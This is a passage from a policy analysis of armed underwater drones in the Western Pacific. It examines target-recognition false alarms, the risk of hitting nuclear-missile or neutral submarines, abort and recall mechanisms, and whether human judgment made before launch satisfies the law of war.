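The 95 percent is the chance of an alarm when an enemy submarine is present. A commander who gives permission in advance needs to know the chance that an enemy submarine is present when there is an alarm. The two differ so much here because there are 199 other contacts for every enemy submarine.

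If the vehicle has four torpedoes and fires one at each alarm, it will on average waste three on wrong contacts, and there is a 42 percent chance that it will waste all four. In the 100-kilometre stretch of the Taiwan Strait considered earlier, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would produce about 100 false alarms a month in peacetime traffic.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share of alarms that are true |
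|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 20% |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 70% |
| One contact in 20 is an enemy submarine | 71% |
| One contact in 2,000 is an enemy submarine | 2% |
| The vehicle needs two alarms, with unrelated errors | 92% |
| The vehicle needs two alarms, but half of the false ones repeat | 31% |
| Two of the other 199 contacts are neutral submarines | 14% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alarms that are true, while better detection hardly changes it. For that share to reach 95 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 4,000. To verify a rate that low, engineers would need recordings of many thousands of different vessels in the waters where the vehicle will operate.

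Listening twice works well if the errors are random, for example if a passing shower caused the first alarm. But if a trawler has a damaged propeller that always sounds like a submarine's, the second reading will repeat the mistake. Real errors probably include both kinds, which is why the table shows 31 percent as well as 92 percent.

Raising the share of real targets among the vehicle's contacts does the most to make its alarms trustworthy. A planner can send the vehicle where there is little traffic, or the navy can warn ships away. An alarm also deserves much more trust if an aircraft detected an enemy submarine in the area an hour earlier, but a vehicle out of contact cannot receive that intelligence.

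Better software for recognising submarines does not exclude neutral ones. Even if the software never confuses a submarine with anything else, only a third of the submarines it identifies will be lawful targets if there are two neutral submarines for every enemy one.

### Hard cases

A target class defined as "submarine" would include neutral and allied submarines. China and Vietnam both bought Kilo-class submarines from Russia, so a Vietnamese boat may sound more like China's own than like an American one. A narrower class, such as "nuclear-powered submarine", would exclude the diesel-electric boats of Southeast Asian navies, but also those of Japan and Taiwan, which China might want to attack. Identifying a submarine's type will be even less useful for determining its nationality if Australia buys Virginia-class submarines from the United States, as planned for the 2030s. Two navies would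 then operate the same type, and one of them might be neutral.

Research vessels pose a less obvious problem because they are often built to be unusually quiet, since noise scares fish and interferes with instruments. A quiet one may sound less like a freighter than the software was designed for. The San Remo Manual exempts vessels on non-military scientific missions from attack but does not protect those that collect data with likely military uses, and a vessel's sound does not reveal the purpose of its survey.

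A hospital ship may sound like any other ship. The US Navy's two large hospital ships are converted oil tankers, and a vehicle with orders to attack tankers during a blockade could easily mistake them for targets. An annex to Additional Protocol I describes an underwater signal that medical ships can use to identify themselves to submarines. It consists of the letters YYY in Morse code, followed by the ship's call sign, at a frequency such as 5 kilohertz. Programmers could bar the vehicle from firing whenever it detects this signal. This would work only if the ship transmitted the signal and its government told the enemy which frequency to expect.

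Decoys mainly endanger the mission. In the 2010 trial that the South China Morning Post reported, the target was itself a decoy. An enemy could deploy cheap noise-makers until the vehicle ran out of torpedoes, and each launch would reveal roughly where the vehicle was. Attacking a decoy harms nobody by itself, but a decoy near a shipping lane could draw a homing torpedo towards a passing ferry.

A submarine that surrenders normally has to surface and signal visually or by radio. When the German submarine U-570 surrendered to a British aircraft in 1941, its crew showed a white flag. A UUV at 100 metres would detect only a noisy submarine near the surface, perhaps noisier because of damage. Since surrender ends the right to attack, a vehicle that cannot detect it can easily make an unlawful attack even if its classifier works correctly.

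Vessels in distress pose a similar problem. A disabled submarine on the seabed makes little noise and might go unnoticed, but the rescue ships above it would be noticed. The submarine's crew can switch on an acoustic beacon, and the software could hold fire in response if it has been programmed to recognize the sound. Each such exception has to be in the software before launch.

### Submarines that carry nuclear missiles

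The most dangerous mistake in defining a target class may be to include American submarines that carry nuclear missiles. In a war between China and the United States, these submarines would be lawful targets, like other warships. But sinking one would destroy part of the force that the United States relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Washington might conclude that Beijing had intended to do so.

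Sound may not distinguish a submarine that carries nuclear missiles from one that carries conventional missiles. The United States built 18 Ohio-class submarines to carry nuclear ballistic missiles and later converted four of them to carry conventional cruise missiles. Both versions have the same hull and basic machinery. SCSPI counted one of the converted submarines in the Western Pacific in 2025, so a Chinese vehicle could encounter one. If engineers trained the vehicle's software to treat the sound of a converted submarine as a permitted target, it would also match the submarines that still carry nuclear weapons.

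Virginia-class attack submarines sound different from the Ohio class, and a navy with good recordings could probably tell them apart under favourable conditions, though the public evidence does not show how often. Recognizing the class would also not be a lasting way to identify nuclear-armed submarines, because the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, due in the 2030s. From then on, two submarines of the same class could carry different weapons, and no sensor on a UUV could detect which one had nuclear weapons aboard.

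The Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American think tank, calls mistaking a nuclear weapon for a non-nuclear one a false negative, and describes the escalation that can follow from a mistake as inadvertent. Something like this happened in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers dropped small practice charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for use and another officer talked him out of it.

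The risk of hitting a nuclear missile submarine grows with each attack. Suppose one in 20 submarines that enter a patrol area carries nuclear missiles, the rest are attack submarines, and the software identifies each type correctly nine times in ten. About 0.6 percent of the contacts it labels "attack submarine" would then be missile submarines. After ten attacks on such contacts, the chance of having hit at least one missile submarine would be almost 6 percent. If the vehicle were authorized to attack any submarine, the chance would be 40 percent. The one-in-20 figure is probably too high for the South China Sea, since American missile submarines can reach their targets from the open Pacific. But it could be too low for a long-range vehicle that operates far from the Chinese coast.

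The American response would depend partly on how Washington interpreted the loss. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that significant non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear forces could be among the extreme circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. One accidental sinking might not reach that level, but it would be hard to prove that it was an accident. The United States could take days to notice the loss, because missile submarines stay silent on patrol, and a UUV out of contact would not have reported its attack to Beijing. Chinese officials could deny responsibility in good faith and then discover that their own vehicle had sunk the submarine.

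Other navies can also use similar target classes against China, which creates a similar risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that China may mistake operations against its attack submarines for operations against its missile submarines and overreact. China has about six missile submarines of its main type, so losing one would remove a much larger share of its sea-based deterrent than the United States would lose with one of its own.

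China's own vehicles could endanger its missile submarines too. Stefanick (2025) reports that these submarines are believed to operate in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea, and perhaps in parts of the East China Sea and the Bohai Gulf. China can protect them there with forces based nearby, and armed UUVs would be a natural addition. CNN (2021) also reported that a satellite image showed a missile submarine in the Taiwan Strait in 2021. A vehicle with orders to attack any submarine would therefore patrol some of the waters where a mistake would do China the most harm.

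A geofence could keep the vehicles away from the missile submarines, but its coordinates would reveal roughly where the submarines hide, both to the staff who program the vehicles and to any enemy who captured a vehicle and read its memory. The navy could draw larger or misleading exclusion areas, but that would leave more water undefended. It could also give its submarines a coded sound signal that tells the vehicles to hold fire, though transmitting it would make a submarine easier to detect.

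Excluding every nuclear-powered submarine from the target class would protect American missile submarines, but because all American submarines are nuclear-powered, the vehicle could no longer attack the fleet that China presumably most wants to stop. Planners could instead accept the risk, restrict such vehicles to waters that missile submarines have no reason to enter, or require a person to approve each attack on a submarine. Approval would not reveal what a submarine carries either, but it would let someone with current intelligence refuse the attack, and the government would at least know what its vehicle was about to do.

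Existing understandings on nuclear weapons do not cover the decision to fire a conventional torpedo at a submarine that carries them. The agreement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024 was that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In a collection published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the Chinese experts Tong Zhao and Li Bin judged that the risk of inadvertent escalation is real and growing, but that Chinese policy choices make it somewhat less serious than many foreign analysts believe. Those choices may restrain Beijing's reaction to a loss, but they cannot determine Washington's.

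### Whether submerged targets suit pre-authorization better

The strongest argument for pre-authorizing target classes under water is that very few civilians are there. Almost every large crewed vessel below the surface is a warship, and no one lives nearby. On land, a sensor that looks for military trucks will also find civilian ones, and people live near the target.

The base-rate calculation supports this argument. If the vehicle can tell whether a contact is submerged, it can rule out nearly all of the 199 wrong contacts. A reliable depth test could therefore help more than a better sound classifier. The torpedo can also be designed not to attack anything near the surface, like the one CAPTOR releases, which would protect a freighter that the software has mistaken for a submarine. The rule would also spare submarines that have surfaced to surrender.

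This argument is good, but it depends on how well the vehicle can judge depth. Passive sonar gives direction much more easily than depth, especially in shallow water, where sound bounces off the surface and the bottom before reaching the vehicle. In a strait 60 metres deep, a large loaded tanker may reach 20 metres down, and a submarine near periscope depth is not much deeper. A torpedo that ignored everything above 30 metres would protect the tanker but also miss submarines above that depth. The rule is easier to apply in the deep South China Sea, although navigation is harder there.

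Civilian activity under water is also growing. Companies use uncrewed vehicles to survey the seabed and inspect cables and pipelines, usually with a crewed ship overhead. These vehicles are civilian objects, so attacking them is unlawful even though nobody is aboard. A torpedo that misses one may also hit the support ship.

The argument covers only harm to civilians, but a planner would also have to weigh other harm from a wrong attack. Sinking a neutral submarine could bring another country into the war. Sinking one with nuclear missiles could change the nature of the war. A nuclear-powered submarine that sinks in a shallow strait leaves a reactor on the seabed, possibly near fishing grounds.

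Some legal judgements may not fit into a target class. Participants in a workshop reported by SIPRI (2023) argued that certain rules require judgements based on context that nobody can translate into technical indicators. For example, a depth of more than 40 metres is a technical indicator, but whether a submarine belongs to a country that joined the war yesterday is not, although a person with a radio could find out in a minute.

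Pre-authorized target classes are easiest to justify for a vehicle that operates for a few days, attacks only submerged contacts, and stays in a small area that neutral submarines have agreed to avoid. A vehicle guarding a coastal state's own harbours might meet those conditions, but one on a month's patrol in the South China Sea probably would not.

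## Abort options

A commander who has authorized attacks in advance may need to stop them before the orders expire, for example because the fighting has ended. An abort option is any way to do this after launch, either with a message or through a condition built into the vehicle or its weapons.

Suppose two governments agree on a ceasefire that takes effect at noon on the tenth day of a 30-day patrol. One of them has six UUVs submerged in different areas, all authorized to attack enemy submarines. Each vehicle rises every 12 hours, on its own schedule, to a depth where it can receive VLF radio. This hypothetical example does not describe any Chinese vehicle.

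| Mechanism | What ends the permission to attack | If no message gets through | Latest possible attack after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall message | The vehicle hears an order to stop | The vehicle goes on attacking until its orders run out | 12 hours if the first message arrives, 20 days if none does |
| Scheduled check-in | The vehicle reports and receives new orders | The operators learn that something is wrong; the vehicle follows whatever its orders say about silence | 12 hours if contact succeeds |
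| Fail-safe default | The permission lapses unless a message renews it | The vehicle holds its fire | 24 hours, if each renewal lasts 24 hours |
| Built-in ending | A timer runs out, or a torpedo reaches the end of its run | Nothing changes | 20 days, if the timer covers the whole patrol |

A designer can combine these mechanisms, and the best combinations use one to cover the failures of another.

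### Recall messages

The ceasefire could begin at any point between two listening times, so a vehicle waits between 0 and 12 hours for the order, and 6 hours on average. But the ceasefire holds only if all six vehicles stop. If N vehicles listen at unrelated times, once every T hours each, the average wait until the last one hears is

T × N / (N + 1)

For six vehicles and 12 hours, that is 10.3 hours.

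This assumes that every message arrives. If one attempt in ten fails at random, perhaps because of rough weather, and the shore station keeps repeating the order, there is a 47 percent chance after 12 hours that at least one of the six vehicles has not received it. The chance falls to 6 percent after 24 hours and 0.6 percent after 36. Repetition does not help a vehicle with a broken receiver, which could attack for another 20 days. With VLF alone, none of the six can reply, so the commander would not know that a receiver was broken.

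An order that reaches the vehicle may also come too late to stop a torpedo already running. At 45 knots, a torpedo covers 15 kilometres in about 11 minutes, and one of the vehicle's listening times will almost never fall within so short a run. Even if the torpedo trails a wire, a person ashore can steer it away only while the vehicle is in contact with shore.

China's test for acceptable weapons is that they "can be suspended by human beings at any time". For a vehicle recalled by message, this could mean that a commander can send the order at any time, which is true of any vehicle with a receiver. It could also mean that the vehicle can receive and obey the order at any time, which would require it to stay shallow, trail an antenna or remain near an acoustic transmitter throughout the patrol.

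### Scheduled check-ins

During a check-in, the vehicle both sends and receives messages. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers who have written about how submarines might operate UUVs, expect operators to control vehicles that are fairly close to the submarine and to have less frequent contact, limited to status updates, with those farther away.

In a ceasefire, the main benefit is that the vehicles reply. A commander who has heard from four of the six vehicles knows which two are still dangerous and roughly where they are. The government could warn the other side to keep its submarines out of those two areas, though this would reveal where its vehicles patrol. The commander would also learn whether any vehicle had attacked since noon, which could matter a great deal if a submarine has gone missing.

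When a vehicle misses a check-in, the people ashore cannot tell why. It may have sunk or damaged its mast, or it may have delayed contact because a patrol boat was overhead. Its orders have to specify what it does after a missed contact. The check-in works as a fail-safe only if the vehicle then stops its attack; otherwise it protects no better than a recall message.

Check-ins are easier to detect than VLF reception, because the vehicle has to raise a mast and transmit. Three minutes at the surface every 12 hours add up to 3 hours in a 30-day patrol, or 0.4 percent of the time, but a single sighting can be enough to lose the vehicle. A cautious navy might therefore allow one check-in every three days, and an order to stop would then take 36 hours on average to reach the vehicle.

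A check-in lets people make a better-informed decision about suspending the vehicle because they can see what it has been doing. But they can suspend it only at the scheduled times, so a check-in meets the "at any time" standard no better than a recall message does.

### Permission that lapses

Under a fail-safe default, the vehicle may attack only for a limited time after each renewal of its authorization. When a ceasefire begins, the commander stops sending renewals, and the vehicle stops attacking once its authorization expires. A vehicle with a broken receiver also stops, because it cannot receive renewals.

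If each renewal lasts 24 hours and the shore station sends one at every listening time, a vehicle's latest renewal is 0 to 12 hours old at noon, so its permission has 12 to 24 hours left, or 18 on average. A recall message takes 6 hours on average, but the delay has no upper limit if reception fails. With both, the recall message stops most of the vehicles within 12 hours, and the permission's expiry stops the rest within 24. The software also has to block firing during the last 11 minutes of the permission, or a torpedo could still be running when the permission ends.

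A permission that expires quickly ends attacks soon after a ceasefire, but it also disarms vehicles by accident whenever messages fail. The next table is for a patrol with 60 listening times, assuming one message in ten fails at random.

| Each renewal lasts | Missed messages in a row that disarm the vehicle | Chance of at least one accidental lapse in 30 days | Longest permission left after the ceasefire |
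|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | Almost certain | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 2 | 42% | 24 hours |
| 36 hours | 3 | 5% | 36 hours |
| 48 hours | 4 | 0.5% | 48 hours |

Extending the time limit from 24 to 48 hours makes accidental lapses about 80 times less likely but adds a day of danger after a ceasefire. These figures are too optimistic for a war in which an enemy jams the signal for days, because the failures would then no longer be independent.

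An accidental lapse in permission need not end the mission if the next renewal restores it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately" for a machine that has lost a permission because the supporting evidence got worse. For a UUV, this could mean that permission lapses on schedule but returns only after the vehicle has received a complete, authenticated renewal and checked its position.

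Renewals can also correct the orders. The shore station could add the name of a country that has left the war or new coordinates for the geofence, and a message this short fits into a VLF broadcast. But a renewal provides little human control if a computer ashore sends it automatically. A person has to decide each time, with current information, that the attacks should continue.

Of the four mechanisms, this one comes closest to keeping a weapon "always under human control", because attacks continue only as long as people keep acting. It meets the "at any time" condition less well, because a commander can decide to suspend the vehicle at any moment but the decision may take up to 24 hours to have any effect.

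### Timers, self-neutralization and the end of a torpedo's run

Built-in endings, such as timers, need no message, so neither jamming nor a broken receiver can prevent them, but they cannot respond to events. A timer that covers the whole patrol would leave all six vehicles able to attack for 20 days after the ceasefire. If a ceasefire is equally likely on any day of the patrol, an average of 15 days would remain. A government whose vehicles had only such a timer could do little except tell its former enemy which waters to avoid.

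A preset limit on the number of attacks is another way to end a mission automatically. The December 2025 draft by the CCW GGE includes such limits among the ways to control a weapon's effects. If a vehicle must return after one attack, it can break a ceasefire only once.

Torpedoes have the shortest built-in time limit. A torpedo that sinks or disarms itself after its run is no longer dangerous within minutes. The Hague rules of 1907 already require torpedoes that miss to become harmless. This safeguard protects ships that pass later but not the ship the torpedo is chasing.

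A mine needs a built-in way to become harmless. The landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as amended in 1996, distinguishes three such mechanisms. Self-destruction destroys the mine, self-neutralization makes it unable to work, and self-deactivation means that an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. The protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, but its standard for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery is a useful comparison. No more than one in ten may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If a navy laid 200 sea mines that only just met that standard, 20 could still be live after 30 days.

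A mine can also have a receiver that detects sound signals around the clock without the mine moving or revealing its position, so it could in principle respond to an order sooner than a UUV that surfaces twice a day. But sound carries a message reliably for only a few kilometres, so a ship or another vehicle would have to come near the minefield to send the order.

China's paper defines unacceptable weapons as those that nobody can "terminate" and acceptable ones as those that human beings can "suspend". Even if a timer counts as a way to terminate an operation, no person suspends anything when it runs out, and a mine that has destroyed itself cannot resume. Under the paper's wording, an automatic end to the operation is therefore weak evidence that a weapon is acceptable.

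### The order to stop in May 1945

At the end of the Second World War, Germany had to stop a fleet of submerged vessels, although its submarines had crews. In early May 1945, Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered all German submarines to cease hostilities. Hours later, on 5 May, U-853 sank the coal ship *Black Point* off the coast of Rhode Island, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047*. American ships then sank U-853 with everyone aboard, so nobody can establish whether the crew had heard the order. On 7 May, in a Scottish estuary, U-2336 sank the last ships lost in the submarine campaign, according to PBS's *U-2336*.

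Other boats surrendered over the following week. Legion Magazine's *German U-boat crews abandon plans to scuttle; surrender instead* describes four Canadian warships intercepting U-889 off Newfoundland on 10 May. The last submarine to surrender to the US Navy did so on 14 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe*. The boats spent much of that time sailing to a place of surrender, so the dates do not show how long the order took to reach them.

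The same account shows how hard it can be to withdraw an order. On 5 May, Dönitz's staff appears to have sent a codeword telling crews to sink their own boats. Dönitz apparently cancelled the order within eight minutes, but crews sank 87 submarines that day. Some crews may have heard the cancellation and gone ahead anyway.

A valid abort order that reached a UUV would probably work better than one sent to a reluctant crew. But a crew that misses the order may still hear the news on a civilian broadcast, or hold its fire because enemy ships have started sailing with their lights on, while a UUV responds only to signals that its programmers anticipated.

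### Objections from the military side

One objection is that listening and reporting make a vehicle less stealthy. This is a strong objection to check-ins, which require it to transmit, but a weaker one to recall messages and renewals, which it only has to come up and receive. The loss of stealth also depends on where the vehicle operates. A vehicle guarding its own country's harbours could stay deep and receive orders by sound from a transmitter on the seabed, while one waiting off an enemy's coast would have no such transmitter and would be in more danger each time it rose.

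Another objection is that an enemy could send a false order to stop. Authentication codes are a good defense, since a guess at a 64-bit code has one chance in about 18 billion billion of being right. The navy must keep its codes secret, and giving each vehicle its own code would limit the damage if an enemy captured one. It also makes sense to demand stronger proof for a message that permits attacks than for one that ends them, because a false renewal of permission to attack after a ceasefire could kill a submarine's crew, while a false order to stop would lose the navy part of a patrol.

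The hardest objection to making every vehicle disarm itself when it loses contact is that an enemy could disable the whole fleet by jamming its communications. An article in War on the Rocks says the American military is preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons increasingly critical. It favours emphasising the judgment of the people who authorise force before deployment, because talk of humans "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight that even existing weapons lack.

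In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small aerial drones whose operators chose the targets on their screens. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), each drone could adjust its flight path and complete the attack by itself even after losing its radio signal. A fail-safe default would have wasted the drones that lost their signal. But the operators had chosen the targets shortly before the attack, so those drones were not acting on weeks-old permission.

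A navy can limit the effect of jamming by making each renewal of a vehicle's permission last longer. A vehicle whose permission has lapsed can still gather intelligence, go home or wait for contact. It may also still deter an enemy captain, who can't tell that the permission has lapsed. The deterrent is weaker once the enemy has learned how long renewals last.

These replies are convincing for interruptions of a day or two, but less so for a weaker navy that expects to lose its radio stations at the start of a war. Such a navy would want each renewal to last for weeks, and a renewal that lasts the whole patrol only sets a time limit.

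### American rules and weapons

The American rules have become less explicit about lost contact. In 2012, the Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms not to select and engage new targets on their own if communications failed. Its 2023 directive omits that sentence, although it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as limited to targets that an operator has selected. Scharre notes that the 2023 directive also requires a geographic limit on engagements, whereas the 2012 version required only a time limit.

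The directive therefore does not prescribe what a fully autonomous weapon must do when it loses contact. A UUV out of contact could keep attacking within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. The directive also requires clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions, and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The second requirement is hard to meet with a recall message under water, because nobody ashore can see how the vehicle is behaving.

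The directive does not endorse the strictest fail-safe default either. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The rules may change often, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for an annual review of the directive.

Besides mines, the directive exempts manually guided munitions, such as wire-guided ones, so it does not cover two kinds of weapon with useful abort options. One exempt mine, the US Navy's Clandestine Delivered Mine, may have a recall system. According to Marine Technology News, budget documents indicate that it can communicate by sound for remote command and control. The Navy has tested the mine with Snakehead, a large UUV, and could also deploy it from the Orca. If the system works as the documents suggest,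 an Orca could lay mines that people can still command remotely, even though the directive does not require it.

### What is known of Chinese designs

Public accounts of China's armed UUVs do not describe a recall signal, an authorization that expires or a self-destruct device. The satellite and acoustic links that sellers list for the UUV-300 and the 40-metre design could carry an order to stop.

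More is known about Chinese mines. The Te 2-1 responds to coded sound signals, and according to Erickson and colleagues, analysts think such signals can also switch off the EM-53, a seabed mine, so that friendly vessels can pass. That would be suspension in the ordinary sense of the word, but only someone close enough to send the signal could do it. A Type 500 or Type 1000 mine set to its longest self-destruct delay, 500 days, could sink a ship more than a year after a ceasefire.

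Chinese engineers therefore have experience with underwater remote switches and self-destruct timers, and could adapt both for an armed UUV. Whether they have done so is unknown. It is also unknown whether the AJX002's mines can receive a signal or end their own mission, which matters more for that vehicle than whether its hull has a recall system.

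## Whether limits set in advance can replace a human decision

Geofences, time limits, target classes and abort options restrict a vehicle while nobody is making decisions about it. A navy could argue that together these limits remove the need for a human decision at the moment of attack. The argument has three premises.

1. The law of war requires judgment from the people who plan and order an attack. It does not require anyone to decide again at the moment of impact.
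2. Conditions under water change so slowly that a judgment made at launch still holds when the vehicle fires.
3. Limits on area, time and target class, with an abort option, keep the remaining error small.

If all three claims hold, human judgment before launch is enough. The full argument is a reconstruction, but delegates in Geneva have defended its claim about planners at length.

### What the law requires of planners

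Additional Protocol I gives that claim good support. Article 57 places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not require anyone to approve the explosion itself. During the GGE's final session, which ended on 4 September 2026, even the ICRC's delegate accepted that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon. The delegate said that people must control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Canada's delegate said that people could act before or during an attack. Israel's delegate listed system design, operating limits, mission planning and activation as ways of exercising judgment.

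According to a separate United Nations transcript, another delegate went further and argued that it matters who determines the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision. But the delegate was referring to people who had chosen a specific target, whereas an officer who permits attacks on any submarine for 30 days has chosen only a class of targets.

Norway's delegate objected to wording that seemed to make a determination before activation sufficient. The delegate said it can be sufficient, but not always, because Article 57 also requires "constant care" and circumstances change. Pakistan's delegate feared that a commander could make a prediction in good faith and treat the duty as fulfilled, even with no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A planner could take care by studying charts and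 traffic for a month, then lose the capacity to act by launching a vehicle without a receiver.

A decision made at the moment of attack can also be wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, believing it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's own equipment showed it climbing. Staff who plan a patrol calmly, with time to consult lawyers, may avoid mistakes that a frightened crew would make. But a crew that discovers its mistake can stop, whereas a vehicle that mistakes one ferry for a warship will make the same mistake with the next similar ferry.

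### Cancelling an attack at sea

Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. It is uncertain how far this duty binds a navy at sea. Article 49 leaves the law of naval warfare largely untouched unless an attack affects civilians on land. A separate paragraph of Article 57, on operations at sea, requires "all reasonable precautions". Lawyers usually read "reasonable" as slightly weaker than "feasible", the word used elsewhere in the article. China could therefore deny that the treaty itself obliges it to suspend one vessel's attack on another. China would find it harder to deny the customary duty, which the San Remo Manual restates for naval attacks.

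The protocol does not specify to whom the danger must become apparent, so software on the vehicle might detect it and call off the attack. Finland's delegate noted in September that every weapon reaches a point after which its human users cannot stop it, but that an autonomous weapon can still abort by itself after that point. This is an advantage over an older torpedo. However, the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 affirms that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The programmers are therefore the ones complying with the law, and only for dangers they foresaw.

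A navy can breach the duty to cancel an attack only if someone detects the danger. Under that duty alone, a navy would benefit from knowing less, so the duties to take constant care and to gather information are important.

A harder case is an officer ashore who learns that an evacuation ship is heading for the patrol area but cannot reach the vehicle. The officer can repeat the abort order by VLF and warn the ship. If both fail, it is debatable whether anyone has broken the law. The protocol's sentence on cancelling an attack makes no exception for cases where cancelling is not feasible, but the Red Cross's study of customary law describes the duty as doing "everything feasible", a standard the officer has met.

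The question then returns to the launch, because the duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapon. A navy that chose a vehicle without a receiver has a poor excuse when it cannot stop the attack. Its best reply is that submarines have always fired torpedoes that nobody can recall. But a 30-day patrol lasts almost 4,000 times as long as an 11-minute torpedo run, and it starts without the decision about a particular contact that precedes a torpedo launch.

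### One attack or many

The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". On that definition, a vehicle that is only listening is not attacking, and one that fires at four contacts in a month carries out four attacks. The duties of planners would then apply to each attack separately, including the one on day 27, even though nobody planned that particular attack or weighed its likely harm against its likely benefit.

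A navy could reply that the whole patrol is one attack. Several NATO states declared when they ratified the protocol that they would judge military advantage by an attack as a whole, not by its separate parts, and laying a minefield is a single decision that may lead to many explosions. But if the patrol is one attack, the duty to suspend it also lasts for all 30 days, and nobody can suspend it if the vehicle has no receiver. In land warfare, Article 51 forbids a bombardment that treats clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. Treating 25,000 square kilometres of sea as one target seems at least as doubtful.

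Both answers therefore create difficulties for a navy that wants to decide only once. Mines avoid the problem mainly through long custom, which a navy cannot easily claim for a vehicle that searches for targets.

The December draft's limit on the number of attacks would help, but the chair's September proposals left it out. The ICRC and Nigeria asked for its return, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Norway's delegate argued that limiting engagements before "some kind of reauthorization" is a very practical way to keep results in line with the commander's intent. If a UUV could attack only once per permission, each attack would require its own human decision, though that decision might be made long before the attack. But the vehicle would have to come up for a new permission just after firing, when enemy ships are most likely to be looking for it.

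### How long a judgment at launch lasts

Depths, ferry routes and the mix of vessels that use a strait in peacetime change little in a month, so a planner can reasonably rely on them. The positions of individual ships change much faster. A freighter at 25 kilometres an hour covers 600 kilometres in a day, so a traffic plot from launch day cannot show which ships a vehicle will meet a week later.

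Political facts can change overnight. On 7 September 1943, a British submarine sank the Italian submarine *Velella* off Salerno. Italy had signed an armistice four days earlier, but the Allies did not announce it until 8 September. The British captain made his own decisions, so the case also shows that a person on the spot is no safeguard when headquarters keeps such a change secret.

A simple calculation shows how much the age of a judgment matters. Suppose that events that would change the commander's mind, such as a ceasefire or an evacuation, happen at random and on average once every T days. The chance that at least one has happened t days after the judgment is

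P = 1 − exp(−t / T)

| Age of the judgment | One such event every 60 days | One every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 2 days | 3% | 18% |
| 30 days | 39% | 95% |

The rates are invented, and most such events would not lead to a wrongful attack. But the pattern holds for any rate. A two-day-old judgment is usually still sound, while the soundness of a month-old one depends on how quiet the war has been.

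Of the judgments made at launch, proportionality is the most likely to become outdated, because a commander cannot know then what sinking a submarine on day 27 would achieve. It might save a convoy, or achieve nothing because the war ends later that day. The claim that conditions change slowly is more convincing in deep water far from shipping lanes, where an attack would put few civilians at risk.

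### Whether the limits fail together

The failure rates of separate limits can be multiplied together only if the limits fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a vehicle endangers a ship only if it strays outside its geofence, misidentifies the ship and misses an order to stop. If each failure happens on one patrol in 20 for unrelated reasons, all three happen on one patrol in 8,000. If a single fault, such as a corrupted mission file, also disables all three safeguards on one patrol in 200, the chance of a complete failure rises to about one in 195, or 41 times the original risk. Halving the geofence's failure rate would then reduce the total risk by only about 1 percent.

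Shared causes are easy to find in an undersea vehicle.

| Event | Area limit | Time limit | Target class | Abort order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff load the wrong mission file | May be wrong | May be wrong | May be wrong | Works if the codes are right |
| The enemy jams radio and satellite signals | Less accurate, because the vehicle gets no fix | Works | Works as before | Does not arrive |
| The vehicle stays deep to avoid a patrol ship | Less accurate | Works | Works as before | Does not arrive |
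| The computer restarts and loses its clock and position | Unreliable | Unreliable | Works as before | The vehicle may listen at the wrong times |
| A neutral submarine enters the area | Permits the attack | Permits the attack | Permits the attack | Works only if someone ashore knows |

Engineering can break some of these links. A separate timer in the torpedo would survive a fault in the main computer, and a vehicle whose clock has failed could be programmed not to attack until it receives a message from shore. Two officers could prepare the mission file independently and compare results. Jamming and deep diving are harder to design around, because the vehicle must come up for both a position fix and an abort order.

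Encountering a neutral submarine is a different kind of problem because nothing has failed. Tighter limits make such encounters rarer but do not make the vehicle better at handling them.

A navy could answer all of these objections by allowing one attack per permission, renewing the permission every day or two with current information and a new position fix, and restricting attacks to submerged vessels in an area that neutral submarines have agreed to avoid. Such a patrol could be defensible, but only because a person would decide again at each renewal. The limits would let the navy make the human decision less often, but would not replace it.

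### American, Red Cross and campaign standards

American policy comes closest to accepting judgment before launch as sufficient. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term and said judgment means broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. An update ordered in June 2026 was due by early September, so the 2023 wording may be out of date. According to the Pakistani delegate's summary, the American delegate in Geneva proposed that people carry out their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use.

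The United States and ten other states, including Britain, Japan and Australia, also submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons "on the basis of" the law of war (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). That approach derives limits from existing duties, so a planner who has met those duties needs no further approval.

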